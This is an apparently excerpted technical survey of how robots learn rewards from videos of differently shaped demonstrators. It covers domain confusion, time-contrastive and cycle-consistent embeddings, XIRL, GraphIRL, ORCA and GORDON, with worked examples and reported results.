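In *In-N-On*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first checked whether a model trained on human and humanoid data needed this method. They trained a small network, called a probe, to distinguish human from robot examples using the model's internal features. The probe was 100% accurate on new data, so they added a domain classifier with gradient reversal. The probe's accuracy shows that the features contained information about who was acting, but not that the model used it to choose different actions.

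*AdvDex* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a practical benefit. Its system is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The domain classifier receives the hand's current joint positions as well as the visual features. Since the joint positions already explain some differences between the hands, training should focus on removing the remaining differences in appearance from the features.

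On a real robot whose hands have 19 degrees of freedom, removing the domain term lowered average success from 73% to 60% on familiar tasks, from 50% to 15% with unfamiliar objects, and from 60% to 30% in an unfamiliar environment. Each test had 20 trials, but the researchers evaluated only one trained policy for each version. The version without the domain term also did worse with unfamiliar objects than both competing models, which scored 35% and 40%, so it may have been an unusually weak run.

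If the human and robot recordings show different tasks, the domain classifier can identify the domain from the objects on the table. Training the features to confuse the classifier would then erase information about the task. *MotionTrans* (2025) avoids this by cutting the actor out of each image and pasting it onto an unrelated textured background before training the classifier.

*EgoBridge* (2025) aims to avoid matching the wrong frames. It aligns features and actions jointly, favouring matches between human and robot examples whose movements are similar after allowing for differences in timing. It raised success on real robots by up to 44 percentage points, but comparing movements may be less informative when the data cover many tasks.

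Hiding the body can also remove information the policy needs. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) considers a model that gives a human image and a robot image identical features. A deterministic network shared by both bodies must then produce the same action for both, which is wrong if the bodies need to move differently. The paper therefore gives each body its own input and output layers. *SCAR* (2026), which applies gradient reversal to features of actions, similarly concludes that even when the features are independent of the body, transferring an action requires knowing which body it came from and which will perform it.

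### Choosing the method and detecting collapse

Domain confusion is still a reasonable choice when the demonstrator and robot differ mainly in appearance or by a moderate change of camera, progress on the task is visible, and the designer can record failures or random movement. It is also a reasonable addition to a model that already learns from the robot's own actions. It is a poor choice on its own when the robot has to do the task differently from the demonstrator, such as when a hand scoops up objects that a gripper must move in five trips.

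When only the camera position changes, a three-dimensional representation of the scene may be a better choice. *Adapt3R* (2025) kept its success rate above 80% on one set of simulated tasks when the researchers rotated the camera. On another set, it was the only method that still succeeded at all when the rotation exceeded 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. Two other three-dimensional methods did badly, so depth information is not enough by itself. If synchronised cameras filmed the same moments, researchers can already match the images by time. In large models, some alignment can appear through pretraining alone.

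Domain confusion also does not check whether the learner can perform a movement. Takebayashi and colleagues add that check by putting their feasibility weights into the classifier's loss.

The training loss cannot show whether the features are useful. If the domain classifier can only guess, training may have succeeded, or the extractor may be outputting identical numbers for every image. To distinguish the two, a designer can freeze the extractor and train new probes on its features, one to predict the domain and another to predict progress, such as the number of pens in the cup. If the progress probe does no better than guessing, the features have collapsed and $\lambda$ is probably too high.

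The domain probe should sometimes score above 50%. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of frames from each domain, and 50% of the frames in one domain and 5% in the other are expert-like. A probe given only whether a frame is expert-like could then identify the domain 72.5% of the time. A much lower score from a well-trained probe suggests that the features have lost information about the task. When the test frames from both domains show the same amount of progress, the right target is 50%.

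It is best to train the progress probe on the demonstrator's frames and test it on the learner's, because this exposes features that match an empty cup with a full one. Cetin and Celiktutan looked for such errors by finding, for each of the learner's images, the demonstrator's image with the closest features. With their information limits, the matches for the pushing and striking tasks reflected the position of the object or ball. With domain confusion, the matches often seemed to reflect the arm's appearance instead.

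The designer needs to repeat these checks during training because accuracy in the digit experiments peaked early and then declined. A few recorded attempts with known outcomes are enough to compare the expert classifier's reward with what happened to the pens. If the reward keeps rising but the number of pens in the cup does not, the designer should return to an earlier version of the extractor or lower $\lambda$.

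## Learning from timing which images show the same moment

Domain confusion works without examples of which image in one domain matches which in the other. Two synchronised cameras can supply matching pairs, at least for a change of viewpoint, because frames they record at the same instant show the same event from two angles. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) used such pairs to train an embedding, a short list of numbers that a network computes from each image. They used two smartphones to film people pouring drinks. One phone recorded the scene from the pourer's point of view, while a second person moved the other around freely.

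### The triplet loss

Training compares three frames at a time. The anchor can be any frame. The positive is the frame the other camera recorded at the same instant, and the negative comes from a different moment in the same recording. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\Big(0,\;\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^n)\rVert^2+m\Big)$$

The loss is zero when the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin $m$, which the researchers set to 0.2. They took this loss unchanged from *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system in which the positive is another photograph of the person in the anchor.

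Suppose the embedding has two numbers, and the first camera's picture of a half-full cup, the anchor, is at (1, 0). The second camera's picture of the same instant, the positive, is at (0.8, 0.6). A slightly later picture from the first camera, with a fuller cup, is the negative, at (0.96, 0.28). The squared distances from the anchor are 0.40 to the positive and 0.08 to the negative, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.52. The network has grouped the pictures by camera. If training makes the positive and negative swap places, the sum becomes 0.08 − 0.40 + 0.2 = −0.12, which counts as a loss of zero.

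To bring the loss to zero, the network has to discard what differs between the cameras and keep what changes over time. If the embedding recorded the camera angle, the anchor and positive would stay apart, which raises the loss. If it ignored the pose of the hand and the level of the liquid, the anchor and negative would get almost the same numbers, because little else changes between neighbouring frames, and the loss could hardly fall below 0.2.

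The network may also keep irrelevant changes that both cameras can see, such as someone walking past. And because all three frames come from one recording, the loss never compares a hand with a gripper. The embedding still matched different objects and bodies, which Sermanet and colleagues found somewhat surprising. They hypothesize that it matches scenes with a similar function because those scenes look partly alike.

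### What the second camera adds

The researchers also trained a version that needs only one camera. For each anchor frame, the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds and the negative is a frame more than 0.4 seconds away. This version can learn from ordinary video, but its training data never shows the same moment from two angles, so the loss doesn't reward it for ignoring the viewpoint.

They trained both versions on 133 pouring sequences, about 11 minutes in total. For each frame of a test video, they found the frame of another video with the closest embedding. They measured how far this match was from the correct position and whether it agreed with the test frame on five attributes, two of which are in the table. "Shuffle and learn" is an earlier method that trains a network to recognise whether frames are in the right order.

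| Embedding | Position error | Average attribute error | Hand touching the container | Liquid in the receiving cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random match | 28.1% | 54.2% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| General image features | 29.8% | 51.9% | 47.4% | 49.2% |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8% | 27.0% | 17.2% | 28.0% |
| Time-contrastive, one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% | 12.6% | 31.9% |
| Time-contrastive, two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% | 7.8% | 31.5% |

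The second camera made a clear difference to matching the hand but almost none to matching the liquid. Even with two cameras, almost a third of matches were wrong about whether the cup contained any liquid, so the evidence that the embedding keeps information about the amount poured is weaker than the argument based on the loss suggests.

### Following one video frame by frame

Once the embedding is trained, the robot needs only one video of a person doing the task. Let $v_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ of that video and $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's camera image at step $t$ of its own attempt. The reward is

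$$R_t=-\alpha\lVert w_t-v_t\rVert^2-\beta\sqrt{\epsilon+\lVert w_t-v_t\rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The squared term matters most when the robot is far from the demonstration. With both weights at 1, a small step closer from a distance of 2 improves the squared term four times as much as the square-root term. At a distance of 0.1, the square-root term improves about five times as much as the squared one. This second, "Huber-style" term therefore helps with fine adjustments late in training.

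Sermanet and colleagues tested the reward on a real robot arm with seven joints. They trained the embedding on about an hour of video, split evenly between people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and robot arms handling cups. The robot clips did not have to show successful pouring, but the researchers found them important for matching the robot's body to a person's. The arm then learned from a single video of a person pouring liquid. The arm itself poured orange beads, and the researchers weighed the beads that landed in the cup.

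After 10 iterations of 10 attempts each, the arm consistently poured most of the beads, up to 189 grams. With a different human video, it took 20 iterations. The arm failed with every other embedding in the table, including the one-camera version, which had learned from the same footage. These results average four runs per embedding. For every embedding, the researchers supplemented the reward by making the arm explore more with its wrist at the start.

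In a simulated task, an arm learned to move plates between dish racks, also in 10 iterations of 10 attempts. It first learned to reach for a plate, then to grasp it, and finally to carry it across and set it down. The demonstrator used virtual reality to move a free-floating gripper, so the two bodies differed less than a hand and a gripper do. The evidence is a video of the result, without a success rate.

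A robot can also use the embedding to copy poses without any reward. A robot moved at random while a network learned to predict the robot's joint positions from embeddings of images of the robot. The researchers then gave the network images of people. The table shows the average error as a share of each joint's range.

| What the network learned from | Joint error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random possible poses) | 42.4% |
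| The robot's own images, without time-contrastive training | 38.8% |
| People copying the robot, with its joint positions as labels | 33.4% |
| The robot's own images, with time-contrastive training | 32.1% |
| All of these signals together | 29.5% |

Time-contrastive training did slightly better than training on labels that took a lot of effort to collect, and the robot learned to lower its torso when a person crouched. But the error of 32.1% was not much better than random, and for one shoulder joint the error was worse than random. No method could have reached zero error, because the bodies differ and people disagreed about how to copy the robot.

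### When the bodies work at different speeds

Pose copying converts each image separately, so it doesn't matter how fast the person moves. The pouring reward compares frame 50 of the attempt with frame 50 of the video, which assumes both bodies do the same things at the same pace. Zakka and colleagues criticise this assumption for tasks that different agents do at different speeds or whose steps can be done in different orders. Pouring is an easy case because the person and the robot both lift a container, tilt it and put it back.

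The pens are a harder case. Suppose the embedding is perfect and encodes only how many pens are in the cup. A hand spends eight steps gathering the pens and drops all five into the cup at step 9. A gripper needs two steps per pen. The table gives the number of pens in the cup after each step and the total penalty from each term of the reward, with weights of 1 and a negligible $\epsilon$.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Squared term | Square-root term |
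|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in the video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Gripper that starts at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 45 | 17 |
| Gripper that waits four steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 9 |
| Gripper that never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The gripper that fills the cup scores worse than the one that waits and delivers only three pens. It scores worse on the square-root term than even the gripper that never moves.

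Differences in pace are common in real data. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 63,830 pairs of human and robot videos covering 145 tasks. The robot took longer in 90.1% of pairs, and the median ratio of robot to human duration was 2.12. On average, 31.7% of the human video passed before the action began, compared with 2.6% of the robot video. In one pair that the team recorded, which shows a carrot being put into a pot, the person starts reaching 39% of the way through the video. At the same point in its own video, the robot has completed three-quarters of its approach.

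One simple correction, used in *ImMimic*, rescales one recording by the ratio of the two durations. But this cannot account for a long pause at the start or a stage that takes unusually long. *BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) measured how often matched frames showed the same phase of a task, using two tasks that people did about 2 and 3.4 times as fast as the robot. Matching frames by their relative position in the recording was right for 25.5% to 60.4% of frames, depending on the task and setting. Matching them with learned features and dynamic time warping, which can stretch each part of a recording by a different amount, was right for 57.8% to 71.7%.

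Warping helped most when the task was repetitive and the human videos came from unfamiliar scenes. In that case, the same features matched 57.8% of frames correctly with warping and 24.7% without. On the other task, warping added only one to three percentage points, even though the difference in speed was larger. *HOST* (2026) reports a similar benefit from matching by progress. At hand-marked events, matching by clock time gave an average error of 0.079 in task progress, while matching by progress gave 0.006.

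### Rewarding the right order at any pace

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, measured how misaligned timing affects a robot's learning. They used ten simulated tasks for a robot arm and sped up most of each demonstration by a factor of five to ten. The body stayed the same, which isolated the effect of timing. They scored each policy by its return as a fraction of the demonstrator's.

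Policies trained with TemporalOT, which matches each frame only to frames with nearby numbers, averaged 0.11. Removing that restriction lowered the average to 0.04, because the reward then ignored the order of events. Policies trained with dynamic time warping, which preserves the order, averaged only 0.01. A learner can earn a high reward from dynamic time warping by waiting at an intermediate stage for most of the attempt, so the method can work for matching two finished recordings and still make a poor reward.

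Their own reward, ORCA, treats every frame of the video as a subgoal and estimates whether the learner has reached them all in order. Let $P_{t,j}$ be close to 1 when the learner's image at step $t$ resembles frame $j$ of the video. The estimate that the learner has covered the first $j$ frames by step $t$ is

$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\}$$

The first option carries forward the learner's earlier progress. The second adds frame $j$, but only to the extent that the learner has covered the earlier frames. The reward at step $t$ is $C_{t,T-1}P_{t,T}$, where $T$ is the last frame of the video, so the learner also has to stay in the final state. With policies first trained using TemporalOT, ORCA averaged 0.50 on the sped-up videos, close to its 0.57 on videos with matching timing. Without that initial training, the average changed little on the sped-up videos but was only 0.33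 on those with matching timing.

ORCA would also solve the simplified pens example. The gripper covers the empty-cup frames immediately, is not penalized for passing through one, two, three and four pens, and gets the full reward once the fifth is in the cup. But a real embedding would probably also register the hand holding five pens at once. The gripper can never match that frame, and every later value of $C$ includes the poor match as a factor. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that a policy will fail if the video contains subgoals it cannot reach, and they leave learning from a different body to future work.

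Matching is also difficult when the demonstrator does several things at once. In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) simulated a demonstrator that did two kitchen tasks at the same time, as a person might with two hands, while the robot had to do them one after the other. They trained their image encoder partly with the one-camera time-contrastive loss. A policy that had learned to follow robot videos completed only 1% of the demonstrated tasks when given the demonstrator's video instead. The policy completed 53% when the researchers also trained it on demonstrator clips that they matched to each robot video by comparing whole sequences of embeddings.

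Another option is to reward progress directly instead of following a reference video. *TimeRewarder* (2025) does this by learning to predict how far apart in time two frames are, but it has difficulty with frequent back-and-forth motion, which could include a gripper's five trips to the cup. Zakka and colleagues instead measure the distance to the finished task in an embedding they train with cycle consistency.

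## Rewarding progress on the task whatever the body

A progress reward rises as the scene gets closer to the completed task, whichever body is acting. To learn one from video, a network has to recognise the same stage of a task in recordings of different lengths, usually without labels for which frames match. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training signal that doesn't need these labels. The method takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video of the same task, then finds the frame in the first video that most resembles that one. If the embedding reflects the stage of the task, this should return the original frame.

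### From one video to another and back

Let $u_0,u_1,\dots$ be the embeddings of the first video's frames and $v_0,v_1,\dots$ those of the second. Picking the single nearest frame would make training difficult, because a small change in the network usually leaves the choice as it was and so shows no direction for improvement. Dwibedi and colleagues use a soft nearest neighbour instead, which is an average of all the second video's embeddings that gives closer ones more weight. Starting from frame $i$, it is

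$$\tilde v=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{-\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert u_i-v_k\rVert^2}}$$

The return trip weights the first video's frames in the same way, by their distance from $\tilde v$, but averages their frame numbers. The loss is the squared error in the frame number:

$$\beta_k=\frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde v-u_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert \tilde v-u_j\rVert^2}},\qquad \mu=\sum_k \beta_k\,k,\qquad \mathcal{L}=(\mu-i)^2$$

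Suppose the embedding is a single number that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 in the first video and 0, 1.5, 3 in the second. Frame 1 of the first video, counting from 0, has squared distances of 1, 0.25 and 4 from the second video's frames. These give weights of about 0.32, 0.67 and 0.02, so the soft neighbour is about 1.05. Comparing that value with the first video's frames gives weights of about 0.19, 0.57, 0.23 and 0.01, so the return index is about 1.07 and the loss is about 0.005.

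The average loss over all four starting frames is about 0.07. A network that gave every image the same embedding would have an average loss of 1.25, because every trip would end at index 1.5, the middle of the video.

The loss does not favour the right order, though. If the second video's embeddings ran 3, 1.5, 0, so that its beginning matched the first video's end, the soft neighbour and the loss would be the same. In practice, one network embeds both videos, and the start of one usually looks more like the start of the other than the end. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) adds a term for the overall order of the matches and reports better alignment.

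Squared error has another weakness. If a trip from frame 1 leads back to frame 0 half the time and frame 2 the other half, the average is 1 and the loss is zero, although the trip never returns to its start. Dwibedi and colleagues correct this by also penalising the spread $\sigma$ of the return:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{(i-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\lambda\log\sigma$$

On videos of people pouring drinks, a simple classifier then identified the phase of the action in 91.8% of frames, compared with 86.2% for the plain squared error. The matched frames were also in the right order more often, with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, rising from 0.61 to 0.85.

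The comparison with time-contrastive training from a single camera is closer. When both networks were trained from scratch, the cycle-consistent embedding predicted progress through the pouring better, explaining 78% of the variation, compared with 61% for the time-contrastive one. When both started from a network already trained on photographs, the figures were 80% and 81%, respectively. Training with both losses gave 83%.

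### From an embedding to a reward

Zakka and colleagues turned this embedding into a reward in their method, XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning).

1. They pool successful videos of one task by several different bodies. They train an image encoder $\phi$ on pairs of these videos with the plain squared-error loss, without labelling which body is in which video.
2. They average the embeddings of all the videos' final frames to get a goal embedding $g$.
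3. They freeze the encoder and use it to score each image of the learner's own attempts:

$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2$$

4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the learner's policy on this reward.

The scale $\kappa$ is the average distance of the videos' first frames from the goal, and it keeps the reward in a range that suits the algorithm. In the example above, both videos end at 3, so the goal is 3 and the squared distances of the first video's frames from it are 9, 4, 1 and 0. The reward therefore rises towards zero as the task advances.

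Because the reward compares each image only with the goal, the learner does not have to match a demonstrator's pace. In the simplified pens example, a frame-by-frame reward scored the gripper that filled the cup below one that delivered three pens. If the embedding again encodes only the number of pens in the cup, and we ignore $\kappa$, the total penalty under the goal-based reward over the same ten steps is 85 for the gripper that fills the cup, 179 for the one that waits and delivers three pens, and 250 for the one that never moves.

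### Tests on an unfamiliar body

To test the reward, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent has to push three blocks into a zone at the top of the screen. The agent's body is either a stick, in one of three lengths, or a round gripper with two arms that open and close. There are 1,000 successful demonstrations for each of these four bodies. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time.

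| Body | Average demonstration, in time steps |
|---|---|
| Long stick | 48 |
| Medium stick | 60 |
| Short stick | 82 |
| Gripper | 111 |

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the encoder on three of the bodies and had the fourth learn the task from the resulting reward. They held out each body in turn, with five training runs per reward. XIRL generalised to the new body significantly better than the three alternatives: a classifier that recognises final frames, a single-camera time-contrastive embedding, and an embedding that matches different bodies by assuming they work at the same rate. The time-contrastive version also used distance to an average goal, so its weaker result comes from the embedding and not from following a video frame by frame. The researchers report these results as learning curves rather than a table of success rates.

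The agents also learned at least as quickly from XIRL's reward as from the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. The true reward doesn't change until a block reaches the zone, while XIRL's also responds to movement towards the blocks and the zone.

The test isolates the effect of shape and strategy, but it is easy in other ways. All the bodies appear under the same overhead camera, and the policies receive the exact positions of the blocks as input, so only the reward is computed from images.

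In a second experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained a reward on real videos of people pushing an object, then used it to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. The arm needed less practice than with the simulator's own reward or with an earlier method that requires hand-labelled pairs of human and robot frames. The figures for the earlier method came from its original publication, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) note in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that XIRL, unlike their own method, used reward from the environment, which may have helped the arm.

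The researchers applied the reward to their films of the longer pens task, which uses two cups, but did not train a real robot. The reward fell when a grabbing tool dropped the pens outside the second cup. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward reached only about half the level of a completed attempt. These examples show that the encoder could follow the task in real images, but not that it could handle a new body, because it had learned from all nine hands and tools in the collection.

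### Aligning objects instead of images

XIRL encodes whole images, so a change in the surroundings can affect the reward. Kumar and colleagues found that when the learner's surroundings looked different from those in the videos, XIRL gave low rewards even to successful attempts, because every image's embedding was far from the goal embedding.

GraphIRL removes appearance before aligning the videos. A ready-made detector draws a box around each object, including the hand or robot. GraphIRL then describes each object by the corners of its box and its distances from the other objects. One small network processes each object, another processes every pair, and the average of their outputs is the frame's embedding. The loss and reward are the same as XIRL's.

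The researchers repeated the X-MAGICAL test, changing the scene as well as the body. They trained the reward in the standard scene and the new body's policy in scenes with random colours and shapes. The gripper succeeded in 58% of attempts with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, and the long stick succeeded in 99% with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL. When they trained the reward in the varied scenes and the policy in the standard one, GraphIRL did better than XIRL for three of the four bodies.

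They then learned rewards from videos of people doing three tasks: 256 videos of reaching for a marker, 198 of pushing an object and 162 of putting a peg in a box. They used each reward to train a policy on a simulated xArm, a jointed robot arm, and then ran the policies on a real one. The table gives successes in 15 trials on the real arm.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
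| Reach | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Push | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Peg in box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL's lead over XIRL is large. It differs from the hand-written reward by only one or two trials, but simulation supports the same conclusion on pushing, where the success rates were 83% for GraphIRL, 51% for the hand-written reward and 19% for XIRL. With only a quarter of the pushing videos (49), GraphIRL still reached 67% success in simulation, compared with 80% for the full set under the same shorter training. Replacing the network that processes pairs of objects with a plain one lowered success to 61%, so the relations between objects matter as well as their positions.

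*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by removing the robot from the description and giving more weight to objects that have moved. The researchers tested how well each reward separates successes from failures on a simulated task of putting shoes in a box. They divided the average total reward of successful runs by that of failed runs. Both totals are negative, so the ratio should be below 1. XIRL's ratio was 0.90, GraphIRL's 0.79 and GORDON's 0.63. When the researchers recoloured the scene, XIRL's ratio rose to 1.76, meaning it scored successes lower than failures on average, while the other two ratios stayed the same.

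Taking the robot out helped GORDON, whose ratio was 0.76 with the robot included, but made GraphIRL slightly worse, at 0.88, so hiding the body does not always improve a reward. These tests used object positions from the simulator, whereas a real detector can lose an object behind a hand. Neither method can score a change that leaves the bounding boxes in place, such as a cup filling with water.

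### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL needs successful demonstrations. Its frame matching makes sense only if all the videos go through the same stages, and its goal embedding is correct only if they all end with the task complete. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested what happens when some demonstrations fail. They added random actions to skilled X-MAGICAL policies and collected 200 training videos per body, split evenly by the number of blocks that reached the zone. Three bodies supplied the demonstrations, and the medium stick had to learn from them.

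With 200 successful videos per body, XIRL taught the medium stick to push in all three blocks quickly. With the mixed videos, the stick could not get any block close to the zone. The goal embedding did not cause this failure, since the researchers computed it from images of the finished task. They suggest that the cycle-consistency loss matched the last frames of failures with the last frames of successes. Consistent with this, the learned reward jumped at the end of a failed attempt.

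They compared two main ways of using human judgement to repair the reward. The first asks which of two videos is better, and trains a network to score images so that the better video usually gets the higher total. If the totals for videos $A$ and $B$ are $T_A$ and $T_B$, the estimated probability that $A$ is the better one is

$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,T_B-T_A}}$$

This removes both the frame matching and the goal embedding. The second approach keeps XIRL but first sorts the videos into groups of similar quality and applies the cycle-consistency loss only within each group. A failed attempt that ends with one block in the zone is then matched with other poor attempts rather than with successful ones.

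| Reward | Judgements needed | Agreement with the true ranking of videos | What the medium stick learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | None | 0.78 | To push in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | Nothing useful |
| Preferences between videos | 5,000 | 0.80 | Much of the task, with little incentive after two blocks |
| XIRL within quality groups | About 600 | 0.52 | Slightly less than with preferences |

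Sorting videos into quality groups did nearly as well as the other repair with about an eighth as many judgements. But the researchers generated the labels from the true reward instead of asking people, so the labels contain no human mistakes. The 18 quality groups are also much finer than the five-point scale the researchers suggest a person could use. Neither repair did as well as XIRL trained on successes alone. If a designer can identify enough successful videos, these results favour discarding the rest.

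The agreement column gives Kendall's tau for 400 new videos of the medium stick. XIRL trained on mixed videos ranked them better than XIRL with quality groups, yet the policy trained on its reward was far worse. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well, so a reward that is right about most recorded videos can still produce a bad policy if it is wrong in a few situations. Mattson and colleagues conclude that a reward's accuracy on recordings does not necessarily predict how well it will train a policy.

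### Repeated steps, reversals and free order

A reward that scores one image at a time cannot distinguish two moments that look the same. Suppose frames 1 and 3 of a video are identical. They have the same embedding and therefore the same return index. The loss is lowest when that index is 2, which is off by one for each frame. If the frames differ only slightly, the network can reduce its loss by using any difference between them, such as a moving shadow unrelated to the task.

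Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to move several objects, where the first and second grasps look nearly identical. Moving pens into a cup is an easy case because the cup shows how many have arrived. If the task is to stir three spoonfuls of sugar into coffee, no image shows how many have dissolved. When a reward model cannot distinguish such steps, its reward curve repeats or stays flat while the demonstrator is making progress. Dwibedi and colleagues' good results do not cover such tasks. They left skipping with a rope and strumming a guitar out of their tests because it was hard to define clear key events in these activities.

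Reversible tasks can be worse. If a robot has to switch a lamp on, check that it works and switch it off again, the last image looks like the first. The reward is therefore highest before the robot moves, and the best policy is to do nothing. A designer can detect this before training a policy, because the embeddings of the first frames will be very close to the goal embedding and $\kappa$ will be close to zero.

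When the steps of a task can come in any order, more than one way of matching two videos can satisfy cycle consistency. Suppose one person sets a table with the plate first and then the fork, and another does the reverse. The network could match the first step of one video with the first step of the other, which would measure progress. It could also match plate with plate and fork with fork, and each frame would still map back to itself. The embedding would then represent which item the person is handling, and distance to the goal would be a poor measure of how much is left to do. A designer can check for this by plotting the reward for successful videos in each order and seeing whether one of the curves falls halfway through.

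Memory can help a model distinguish moments that look alike. REMORA, a model built by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, carries forward a summary of earlier images. It predicts a probability for each possible progress value rather than a single value. If the image could show a task that is 20% or 80% complete, an average of 50% would match neither stage. REMORA picks whichever likely value is closest to its previous estimate. It tracked progress more accurately than an earlier model on two jobs, turning parcels so that their labels show and scanning medicine bottles. The study supports the use of memory, but it doesn't test a change of body because all 3,156 recordings come from one model of robot. People also had to mark the stages and errors.

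### Learning from successes alone

An encoder trained only on successful demonstrations gets no examples of failures such as a dropped pen. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has to generalise to situations absent from the training videos. An agent early in training spends most of its time in such situations.

Larger reward models often make the problem harder to notice, because their progress labels are based on elapsed time. *Large Reward Models* (2026) samples videos from 24 sources, including two collections of people handling objects, and labels each frame from 0 to 1 by its relative position in the recording, so a frame halfway through counts as half finished. This needs no annotators, but elapsed time can differ from progress, and the difference varies systematically between bodies. In the human and robot pairs described earlier, the people typically started much later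 in their videos than the robots did, so these labels would rate an untouched scene as almost a third complete in the average human video.

Some researchers create examples of failure by playing parts of a successful video backwards, so that progress falls. Wang and colleagues warn that these reversed clips can be physically implausible and may not resemble real mistakes. For example, reversing a video of a pen being put in a cup shows the pen rising into the hand, whereas in a real failure the pen might slip and roll off the table. Wang and colleagues instead label progress as falling during real, annotated errors and rising again as the robot recovers.

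*Robometer* (2026) also learns from comparisons between whole attempts. In one illustrated attempt to put a marker in a pen holder, its progress estimate rose as the robot approached and dropped sharply when the marker fell. RoboReward, another recent reward model, still gave a high estimate. A designer can check any reward the same way by recording a few deliberate failures, preferably with the learner's own body, and seeing whether the reward drops when the attempt goes wrong.

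### High scores for unfinished tasks

The learner maximises total reward, which does not always mean completing the task. In the pens example, the hand in the video delivers nothing until step 9. With the number of pens as the embedding, the hand's total penalty over ten steps is 200, compared with 179 for the gripper that delivers only three. If neither delivers any more pens, it takes six more steps for the hand to have the lower total penalty. So if attempts end early, the reward favours gradual strategies over ones that make progress late, even when the demonstrator used a late one. A real encoder would probably give the hand some credit for holding the pens, which would reduce this effect.

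The policy that Mattson and colleagues trained on preferences had a similar fault. It tried to get as many blocks as possible into the zone in one push, and its reward gave little incentive to fetch the third block after two had arrived.

Partial credit can also encourage a learner to stop just short of the goal. When a simulated arm ran into a drawer instead of opening it, XIRL rewarded it for moving in the right direction. Zakka and colleagues consider this better than a reward that stays at zero. They are right that a beginner needs such guidance, but once an arm has learned to press against the drawer, every small change may lower its score. Kumar and colleagues show an attempt at reaching in which GraphIRL's reward rose almost steadily to the end, although the gripper never got close enough to succeed.

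Protopapa and colleagues measured how much this matters on four longer tasks, each with two or three stages. The robot opened the shoe box in 66% of runs with XIRL's reward and 60% with GraphIRL's, but it never completed a task with either. GORDON's average completion rate was 74%. It splits each task into stages where the reward rises suddenly during the demonstrations, then trains a separate reward and policy for each stage. It also trains a classifier to recognise each stage's final frames and adds a bonus to the reward when the classifier's confidence is high.

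On the shoe task, the bonus made the difference between success and failure:

| Reward for each stage | Opens the box | Places the first shoe | Places the second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal only | 86% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance plus learned bonus | 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Distance alone was enough for a stage that tolerates imprecision but nearly useless for the precise stages, where many unsuccessful positions lie close to the goal. Learned rewards do not fully explain the failures of XIRL and GraphIRL, because the robot also completed none of the four tasks with a hand-written reward for the whole task. Writing a reward for each stage raised that average to 49%. The demonstrations came from people operating the robot in simulation, so this comparison covers long tasks but not different bodies.

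Other recent rewards replace distance to a final image with measures based on object motion or video prediction. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tracks points on objects in first-person human videos and learns a reward from how they move. With an hour of practice on a real robot, it raised the success rate on a task by over 30%. XIRL was not tested this way. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, translate the learner's images to look like the demonstrator's, then reward the learner when a model trained on the demonstrator's videos assigns the next frame a high probability. This worked better than domain confusion on most of their simulated tasks, but the bodies differed only in colour or thickness. A gripper that makes five trips would probably score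 badly, because a model of the scooping hand would assign its behaviour a low probability.

### Checking a reward before and during training

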